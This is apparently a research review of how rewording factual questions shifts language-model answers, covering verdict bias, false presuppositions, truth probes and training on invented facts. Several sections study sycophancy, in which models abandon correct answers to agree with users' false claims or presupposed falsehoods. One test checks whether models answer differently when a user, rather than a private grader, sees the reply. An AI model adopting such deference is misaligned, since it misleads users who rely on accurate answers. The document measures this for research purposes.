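When answering with letters, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, tended to give the affirmative answer whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". This held with five pairs of labels and at three levels of reasoning, where the attachment ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. An ordinary test that reversed the question would miss this, passing Luna while flagging Sonnet 4.5.

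Luna's word term is near zero in the yes/no format, even though it should include any preference for the affirmative verdict. Either a preference for the word "no" cancelled that preference, or the preference for the affirmative verdict arises mainly when other labels replace "yes" and "no". In the second case, we could infer little from it about how Luna answers an ordinary yes/no question.

The attachment also depended on how Huang reversed the question. In a further experiment, Huang changed the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that "yes" endorsed a different course of action in each version. Luna's verdict attachment then fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The result for Sonnet 4.5 is weak for a different reason, which is that many of its replies didn't fit the required format and only 43% of the planned sets of matched questions were complete.

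Reasoning reduced some of these effects. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's overall bias hardly changed with more reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

### From dilemmas to facts

The part of Huang's analysis most likely to carry over to facts is the finding that bias appears where a model is undecided. Huang describes each pair of answers with

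p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance, measured separately with rating scales. The size of the pull from the question's form is m, and s shows how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. At a stance of zero, the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, a bias of 0.64. At a stance of 0.8, they are 0.996 and 0.92, a bias of only 0.07, although the pull is equally strong.

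A small measured bias can therefore mean either that the answer word has little pull on the model or that the test contained no close calls. The pull seems to be weak for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, since 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near-ties for the model and the fitted pull was still close to zero. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning also had little bias, but its answers switched so sharply from one side to the other that the data can't show how strong a pull would be needed to change them.

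For a factual question, θ would represent how strongly the model's information favors one answer. The formula would then predict little bias on well-known facts and more on obscure ones, which is roughly what Song and colleagues found. A test of only well-known facts could therefore miss a strong yes-bias, just as it can miss the effects of option order.

The effects may not be the same size for factual questions. Huang didn't test questions with known answers, and "approve" and "oppose" may affect models differently from "true" and "false". Most factual tests make a claim false by changing its content, such as replacing Edinburgh with London, and leave the rest of the question alone. That is closer to changing the whole question than to swapping one verb, so Luna's large verdict attachment may matter less in those tests.

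Huang also avoided the answer words by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model classify them. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and the decisions agreed well with the models' ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87). The equivalent for a factual question is to ask where Redpath died, which removes any bias toward "yes" or "no" but requires the model to recall the city.

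## Leading questions and built-in assumptions

A question can suggest an answer without changing the fact it asks about. All four questions below concern the false claim that Anne Redpath died in London, but the last three suggest that it is true.

| Wording | What it adds to the neutral question |
|---|---|
| Did Anne Redpath die in London? | Nothing |
| Anne Redpath died in London, didn't she? | A signal that the speaker expects a "yes" |
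| I think Anne Redpath died in London. Is that right? | A statement of what the speaker believes |
| Why did Anne Redpath die in London? | The assumption that she died there |

The tag question, which ends in "didn't she?", is a paraphrase if only literal meaning counts. The version with "I think" contains the neutral question but adds what the speaker believes. The "why" question asks for a reason, so it isn't a paraphrase. It also has a false presupposition, meaning it takes something untrue for granted, and a good reply would point this out.

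A neutral paraphrase gives a model no reason to change its answer. A speaker's stated belief does give it weak evidence, since people who name a city are right more often than chance. An answer that changes after "I think" therefore suggests that the model gave the belief too much weight, not that it failed to recognise the question. A model that answers a "why" question with "because" may have accepted the question's presupposition, or it may only have done what the question asked.

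### Questions that ask for agreement

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes/no questions by replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym, or by adding a weaker or stronger phrase seeking agreement. Many of the open-source and commercial models they tested answered "yes" more often when the question included such a phrase. The models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. An antonym normally reverses the correct answer, as when "Is Ben Nevis higher than Snowdon?" becomes "Is Ben Nevis lower than Snowdon?", so a model biased toward answering "yes" will contradict itself.

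The same researchers had compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after rewording in *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025). Antonyms and markers of the speaker's attitude each tended to make answers less consistent. Solved examples in the prompt reduced this inconsistency. It also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so it can't come entirely from later training on responses that people preferred. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different task, judging the meaning of words in legal disputes. Adding a negation to a question that asked for agreement shifted the judgements of a Llama 70B base model by 44 points and those of its instruction-tuned version by 46.

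Tag questions can lower agreement as well as raise it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options and limited replies to "yes" or "no". Agreement was 7 points lower on average for "Luna is the better choice, right?" than for "Is Luna the better choice?" The tag tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones. Agreement rose 7 points for Claude 3 Haiku and fell 39 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

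However, asking "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Both wordings reveal what the user prefers, so the newer models can't simply have learned to discount a user's preference. Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request. The measured effect also depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. The tag lowered agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?", but by only about one point when the prompt named both cats.

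These figures show that a tester needs more than one neutral wording as a baseline. They don't measure how often a tag would make a model get a fact wrong, because the decisions have no correct answer.

### False presuppositions

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of presupposition. At the lowest level, the user asks whether a claim is true. At the second, the user mentions having heard the claim, and at the third, the user presents it as accepted and asks for evidence. At the top two levels, the user asks for an article or report supporting the claim, so these are writing tasks rather than questions.

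A second language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was neutral, so the scores reflect the content of the answer, not its politeness or warmth. The table compares the neutral level with the one that presents the claim as accepted.

| Model, with reasoning | True claims, neutral | True claims, presupposed | False claims, neutral | False claims, presupposed |
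|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66.9% | 76.2% | 78.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.6% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.3% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.3% | 86.1% | 84.0% | 76.4% |

*Share of replies that agreed with true claims or disagreed with false ones.*

When the question presupposed the claim, every model became more accurate on true claims and less accurate on false ones, by similar amounts. The sum of the two accuracies, which measures sensitivity to the facts, fell by only one to three points. The models could still tell true claims from false ones almost as well, but they agreed with both more often. A test containing only false presuppositions would have shown only the drop in accuracy.

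Much of the failure to reject false claims occurs even when the question doesn't presuppose them. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of false claims when the wording was neutral and 24% when the request presented them as accepted, so the wording added about eight points. Sathyanathan and colleagues' headline figure is that reasoning models fail to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions, but this averages over all five levels, including the neutral questions and the writing tasks.

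The size of the wording effect is uncertain for two reasons. Asking for evidence in favour of a claim encourages a supportive reply, even from a model that would otherwise dispute the claim. The judge was also less reliable on requests that presented the claim as accepted, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement with human labels, maximum 1) of 0.88, compared with 0.97 on neutral requests.

Reasoning improved overall accuracy but did not consistently make models less susceptible to presuppositions. The drop in accuracy on false claims between these two levels was smaller with reasoning for four of the six models tested, and larger for Qwen 3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reasoning, models also gave fewer neutral replies and, on inspection, sounded more confident, which made some wrong answers more persuasive.

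Teaching a system to challenge presuppositions can make it reject true ones. A common method is to list a question's presuppositions and check each one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that the checking step rejects too many true presuppositions because it can't prove them, which makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

### Claims attributed to the user or to someone else

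Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with a user "sycophancy". The term covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates repeating a user's false claim from praising the user, and only the first changes the answer to a factual question.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. They presented the suggestion in 21 ways, including "I think the answer is X", "My friend said that the answer is X" and "ChatGPT said the answer is X". The models answered in a word or phrase, and a program checked the answer by matching strings, so a change of tone alone would not affect the result.

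Averaged over nine topics, a wrong suggestion turned 19.5% of the models' right answers wrong, and a correct suggestion fixed 52.8% of their wrong answers. But even with a correct suggestion, 4.5% of right answers became wrong, so altering a prompt can change an answer even without adding a false claim. The scoring may also count some acceptable answers as wrong. For example, when asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models often adopted a suggested label that was broader or narrower than the expected one, such as "snake", "reptile" or "viper".

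The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the claim to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. Repeating X in reply to the "we" wording is hard to interpret as a factual error, because the question is about what "we" think and the prompt has just stated that. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

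*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. It took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro that each model had answered correctly, then added a claim that one of the wrong options was right. The models chose that option more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

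*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), an earlier study, also found more sycophancy after "I believe" than after "They believe". An unsupported claim therefore seems to influence a model more when it comes from the user than when it comes from someone else.

### Deferring or treating the claim as evidence

A model that changes its answer from "Edinburgh" to "London" after a user says "London" may have learned the correct answer but deferred to the user, or it may have had no firm answer and treated the user's claim as evidence.

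Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.6 and London 0.4, and the claim multiplies the odds of London against Edinburgh by four. The odds of Edinburgh to London become 0.6 : 1.6, so London rises to 0.73 and the answer changes. If Edinburgh starts at 0.95 and London at 0.05, the same claim leaves Edinburgh at 0.83. If the model is weighing evidence sensibly, an unsupported opinion should therefore rarely overturn a firm answer.

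A tester could look for this difference as follows:

1. Ask each question in several neutral wordings. Separate the facts that the model gets right every time from those it gets right only sometimes.
2. Repeat the questions with a wrong answer attributed to the user, and again with an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control.
3. For each group of facts, subtract the changes caused by the irrelevant sentence from those caused by the false claim.
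4. Repeat the test with the false claim attributed to sources of different reliability.

If a model changes its unstable answers more often than its stable ones, that doesn't by itself settle the question, because any constant pull toward the user's answer, including plain deference, most easily changes answers the model only narrowly favors. It is more informative to measure how often stable answers change in response to an unsupported claim, and whether better sources change more answers.

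Seo and colleagues come close to comparing stable facts with unstable ones. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of three reference models answered it correctly. In geography, history and science, wrong suggestions overturned 42% to 47% of right answers to the hardest questions, and 9% to 11% of right answers to the easiest. This fits the idea that models rely on a suggestion when they are unsure. But a question that is hard for the reference models may be easy for the model being tested. A right answer to a hard question is also more likely to be a lucky guess, which any change of prompt could overturn.

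Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested only stable facts, defined as those a model answered correctly in both the original wording and one paraphrase. They then presented the model with the same wrong answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the wrong answer confidently, then insisting on it, and finally appealing to authority. They stopped when the model explicitly adopted the wrong answer, and asked the question again in the same conversation and in a new one.

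| Model | Stable facts | Wrong answer adopted | Then correct, same conversation | Then correct, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

*The last two columns are shares of the facts for which the model had adopted the wrong answer.*

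The recovery in a new conversation is unsurprising, because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, and a question it answered correctly before should usually get the same answer again. The results within the same conversation are more informative. Both Qwen models usually returned to the right answer while the false claim was still in the conversation, which is hard to explain if they had treated the claim as strong evidence. Llama 3.2 3B rarely did so. The follow-up questions were also worded differently from the originals, which could have affected the answers too.

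In a better-controlled test on 46 of Llama's cases, the final question and its instruction to ignore earlier claims stayed the same. Llama answered 16 correctly after the full conversation, and 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The conversation clearly kept Llama from giving correct answers it could otherwise produce. But these are small models under repeated pressure, and two wordings are a weak test of stability. Answers that stayed the same across ten neutral wordings might also withstand more pressure.

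Studies differ on whether models give more weight to sources that seem more reliable. Shapira and colleagues told models how often a source had been right before. The models followed its wrong answers more often as that figure rose, as they should if they treat claims as evidence. In Seo and colleagues' test, however, accuracy changed by at most two points between users who claimed expertise in the subject, claimed it in another field or denied having any. A model that weighed evidence well should have responded more to these differences in claimed expertise.

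Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against approval-seeking. However, both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

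Evidence from inside the models doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations either. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that user opinions suppress learned knowledge in a model's later layers, which is what we would expect if the model has learned the fact but defers to the user. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy to zero in each of two small open-weight models. The models then followed users' false claims less often, but also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. About a third of the chosen parameters were selected again when the researchers used only claims from reliable sources, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection on new samples. Deferring to a user and learning from a source therefore seem to depend on some of the same parameters, so training a model to resist false claims could also make it ignore useful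 corrections.

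## Whether internal representations of facts stay the same across wordings

Suppose a model writes "Edinburgh" after "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "London" after "Anne Redpath's life ended in". The answers don't show where in the model the two runs diverged, so researchers look in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token.

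Rewording a question always changes some of a model's activations, but the part that represents the answer may stay the same. Researchers can study whether it does by comparing activations across wordings, altering them to see whether the answer changes, or training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as truth from the activations.

### Comparing activations across wordings

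Elazar and colleagues filled their ParaRel patterns with different subjects and recorded the last layer's activations at the gap where the answer goes. A clustering program grouped these activations mostly by sentence pattern, so a sentence about the capital of Wales would typically be grouped with sentences of the same pattern about other places, rather than with other wordings about Wales. This was true even for capital cities, where BERT-large's answers are highly consistent. Across relations, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with the consistency of the answers, except in one version of BERT-large. Differences in wording can therefore move activations far apart without changing the answer.

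Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked only for the part that carries the answer. Rana, an independent researcher, asked four models 2,256 questions about countries, cities, languages and sports, in up to three wordings each. One reworded "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" as a casual message that began with "Hi". For each answer, Rana averaged the activations at the last token of every question that received it. This average is the answer's centroid:

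centroid of "Argentina" = mean activation over all training questions that the model answered with "Argentina"

Rana then checked how often the nearest centroid belonged to the answer the model gave for questions about other people, towns and films. Rana rescaled the activations before measuring distances so that a few very large numbers wouldn't dominate.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Answer identified, centroids from all wordings | Answer identified, plain centroids and reworded questions |
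|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 86% | 85% |

*The last two columns use activations from 90% of the way through each model.*

Rewording the questions made almost no difference to the share of answers that could be identified. Shuffling the answers among questions lowered that share to between 6% and 8%, and a method that used only the spelling of the question reached 11% to 18%. In all four models, the share jumped at a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the model.

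These results are compatible with those for BERT, because an activation can vary mostly with the wording and still carry the answer in a small part of its numbers. But the centroids depend on the answer the model gives, right or wrong. If a rewording changes the answer from "Edinburgh" to "London", the activation should move to the London centroid. Rana's test therefore shows that a model represents the answer "Edinburgh" in much the same way after different wordings, but not that it recalls "Edinburgh" under each of them.

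### Changing an activation to change the answer

A property that researchers can read from activations may play no part in producing the answer. Rana tested this by taking questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifting the last token's activation at one layer:

new activation = old activation + (centroid of right answer − centroid of wrong answer)

Near the end of the network, this shift toward the right centroid produced the right answer for 83% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model. Shifts of the same length in random directions produced it for 2% to 4%. Before the layer where the answer became identifiable, the same shift toward the centroid corrected the answer for at most 1% of the questions.

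This is good evidence that the centroids lie along directions the model uses. The late shifts are weaker evidence than their success rate suggests, because a large change close to the output could insert the answer almost directly, as Rana acknowledges. The shifts also start from a known right answer, so they don't show that the model had recalled that answer itself.

Near misses are more informative about what the model had recalled. Rana defined these as questions a model got wrong in free text but right in multiple choice, in at least three of four option orders. They made up 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and 6% of Llama 3.2 1B's. At the layer where answers became identifiable, the right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second for near misses and between fourth and eighth for other errors. Output probabilities separated the two groups about equally well, so most of this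 information is available without examining the model's internal representations. The study covers only short questions with 62 possible answers and models of up to nine billion parameters.

### Training a probe on true and false statements

Instead of identifying a particular answer, many studies look for a general signal of truth. They give a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and train a probe to separate the true ones from the false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define a linear probe as

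P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation at the statement's last token, μ is the average activation in the training set, w is the list of weights the probe learns, and σ is again the logistic function. For example, if each activation had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1, a statement with a centred activation (h − μ) of (0.8, 0.1) would get a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. One at (−0.5, 0.4) would get −1.4 and 0.20. The weights define a direction, and the further a statement's activation lies along that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

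Studies usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, and 0 means it ranks every true statement below every false one.

A probe's high AUC on new statements shows that the activations contain information that separates true from false statements of that kind. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the probe is tracking truth. In a set of simple statements about cities, the true ones also pair names that often occur together and contain claims that people commonly write. A probe could rely on either property.

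Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They gave the model pairs of opposite statements, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions, training reduces

loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

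The first term penalises a probe if its two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises it for giving both versions 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Neither term measures truth, so a probe that detected which of the two statements people make more often would achieve an equally low loss.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements labelled true or false and reported directions in models' internal representations that separate the two across topics and sentence structures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the statement. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the word-based classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, where chance is 0.5. The probes scored 0.97 for models with 13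 and 70 billion parameters. The wording can't explain the probes' success, so they must have used something the models had learned.

Transfer between opposite wordings was much worse. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the larger one. A score of 0.07 means the probe was wrong about almost every statement. It had apparently learned something like "the first number is larger", which matches the truth in the first set and is its opposite in the second.

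In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that non-linear probes of the type Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 failed on negated versions of their training statements. They also argued, for conceptual reasons, that even if models have beliefs, methods like this one and that of Burns and colleagues are unlikely to find them.

Poulis and colleagues found that the failure on negation depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements but had an AUC near zero on negated ones. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern, because "Paris is not in France" pairs the right names and is false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement.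 The failure in the earlier layers is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a more general signal of truth, but a probe that works perfectly on one kind of sentence may be detecting something other than truth.

### Does the separation survive rewording?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements in five ways and tested whether true and false ones remained separable:

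- inserting, deleting or replacing one to five characters
- adding stray punctuation marks, at intervals from every 25 characters down to every 5
- reversing the clause order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- translating the statement into French or Spanish
- negating the statement, which also reverses its truth value

The researchers tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One dataset contained simple true and false statements, and the others paired questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA with right and wrong answers. The researchers trained a new probe for each altered version of the data. A probe trained on the original wording may fail on new wording only because it learned the wrong direction. If a new probe trained on the altered text also fails, the information has become harder to recover from the activations themselves.

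The probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The AUC fell as the alterations made the text less probable under the model, as measured by perplexity (*e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token). The table shows the slope of this decline for non-linear probes. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
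|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on superficial resemblance to the training data and may weaken with scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decline was at least as fast on the MMLU questions the model answered correctly as on MMLU as a whole.

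The comparison between models is doubtful. The paper calls these slopes standardised, but if both quantities were standardised within each model, no slope could be steeper than −1. The slopes therefore probably depend on both how much each model's perplexity rises and how much its AUC falls. If misspellings raised a model's perplexity only slightly, its slope would be steep even if its AUC fell only a little. This could make Llama 3.1 70B look brittle and the Gemma models look robust.

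The alterations are also very different from ordinary rewording. A sentence with a stray punctuation mark every five characters is not a paraphrase, and a typing error in "Redpath" may hide who the statement is about. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that more natural rewordings would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically. They also chose the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered versions. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differs between tasks, so some of the information may have been easier to read from another layer.

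Negation was an exception, since probes trained on negated statements worked as well as those trained on the originals. Haller and colleagues infer that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe, not from the model's activations.

Studies that keep the original probe and change only the wording have found very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers. The direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Replacing a few words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the question into another language and back. If distance from the original wording were the cause, heavier rewording should have lowered the AUC more,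 so the drop may come from something else the three tests share.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for a probe trained on original answers and tested on reworded answers to new questions. This is a much milder test, because the rewordings only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the answer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found consistent truth directions in only some models, and stronger ones in more capable models. Their probes transferred from simple statements to logical variations and to question answering, though less well to harder sets of questions.

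None of these studies compares a model's activations for two wordings of the same question when the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. That comparison would give the most direct evidence about why the answer changed.

### Knowledge that the written answer doesn't show

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model's activations contain facts that its answers leave out. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S,

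K(q) = share of pairs (right answer, wrong answer) in which S gives the right answer the higher score

By this measure, the model has full knowledge of the fact if K equals 1. The researchers compared a linear probe on the activations with three scores based on the model's outputs: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled each model 1,000 times per question to get candidate answers, and added the right answer if it never appeared.

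The probe ranked answers better than every output-based score in all three models. Its relative advantage over the best output-based score averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. On about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

A K of 1 means that the probe ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, even if it rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 usually wrote "BMW", a company that makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, so K was 1. But it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct and "Volvo" 0.080, compared with 0.065 for "BMW Group".

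The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled answers to questions of the same four kinds. When the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose to 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.3% for choosing the answer with the highest probability. The probe's accuracy was 32.0% if the right answer was always among the candidates.

*Inside-Out* gives good evidence that a model's written answer can understate what its activations contain. The paper's definition of knowledge averages a score, K, over all paraphrases of a question, but its experiment used only one wording of each question to limit computation. It therefore did not test whether the probe of those activations would rank the same answer first after a rewording.

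### Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed that a direction can reverse its meaning when the text before a question changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each answer already filled in, and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised the result as a margin:

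margin = Σ [score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer]

The margin is positive if factual answers score higher overall and negative if nonfactual answers do. The first probe was trained on questions without any earlier conversation, and its scores reversed when a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation showed the model giving wrong answers on purpose. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the model was expected to give.

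They then replayed two written conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it claims spiritual powers connected with chakras. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
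|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness of the model | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

*Share of Gemma 3 27B's answers that matched the answer labelled as factual.*

When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the margin reversed as the role changed. It changed much less after science-fiction stories on similar themes. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, not as a change in the factual information stored in the model. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues was even less stable. After a long conversation, it did not reliably identify factual answers even to general questions.

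This study didn't reword its questions, so its results don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase. They do show that a probe can pass tests on general facts, and even on deliberately reversed answers, and still mislabel answers to a particular group of questions. So if a probe's output changes between two wordings, a tester can't assume that the probe's direction represented the same thing both times. The study also doesn't show that this direction causes the model's answers, because the activations were taken at a point where "yes" or "no" was already in the text.

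### Three explanations

One explanation for changed answers is that the model has a single representation of the fact but doesn't always use it. Most current models process text from left to right, so the activations for a token depend only on the text up to that point. In the Redpath example, "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" both begin with her name, so such a model computes exactly the same activations for the name in both. The difference that leads it to write "Edinburgh" in one case and "London" in the other must arise after the name.

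Rana found that by the layer where an answer becomes identifiable at the last token, the activation usually lies nearest to the answer the model is about to give, even if that answer is wrong. The failure therefore usually happens earlier, when the model draws on what it has computed about Redpath, rather than when it turns a recalled city into a word. The near misses and the results of Gekhman and colleagues show that the right answer can still be a close second. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a small example of a late failure, in which two wordings of an instruction led to the same correct value, 10, at a late layer of Llama 3.2 3B, but the model wrote "10" after one and "14" after the other.

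Another explanation is that the model stores the fact separately for different wordings, so that it retrieves "Edinburgh" from "passed away" but nothing from "life ended". The grouping by pattern in BERT seems to support this, but it appeared even where the answers agreed. The decline that Haller and colleagues found doesn't clearly support it either, because if each wording had its own intact representation, a new probe trained on that wording should still succeed. A failure after retraining suggests that the model extracted less information from the damaged text. But Rana's shared centroids don't rule this explanation out, since models could store facts separately for each wording and still represent the answer in the same way once they had retrieved it.

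The remaining possibility is that the probes track something other than truth, such as which names belong together, what people usually say, or which answer the context calls for. The reversals under negation, between "larger" and "smaller", and during conversations show that this happens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the true answer always matched the answer the model was told to give in a probe's training examples. The probe failed when the two differed, although another probe could still recover the truth from the activations. A probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode (*Not One Belief*, 2026). This possibility weakens the evidence from truth probes on both sides, because a probe that fails after rewording may have been tracking the wrong property from the start. It matters less for Rana's interventions,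 which changed the answers themselves.

Current evidence fits better with a shared representation of each answer that the model retrieves unreliably than with fully separate representations for each wording. A direct test would start with facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. It would check whether the correct answer ranks higher in the failed run than correct answers do for facts the model never gets right. Researchers could then copy activations, layer by layer, from the successful run into the failed one. The earliest layer where this restores the correct answer would show where the two wordings began to lead to different answers.

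## What training experiments show about how facts are stored

Outsiders rarely know which sentences about Anne Redpath were in a model's training text. If the model answers "Edinburgh" to one wording of a question and "London" to another, the training text may have stated the fact in only one phrasing, or it may have included one of the questions with its answer. Researchers can separate these cases by training a model on invented facts, because they then decide which facts the text contains and in how many wordings.

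### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A biography states these facts in six sentences, each built from one of about 50 templates. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on everyone's biographies and nothing else.
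2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half.

The model had read biographies of the people in the last step but no questions about them, so it had to draw on what it had learned from the biographies.

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
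|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

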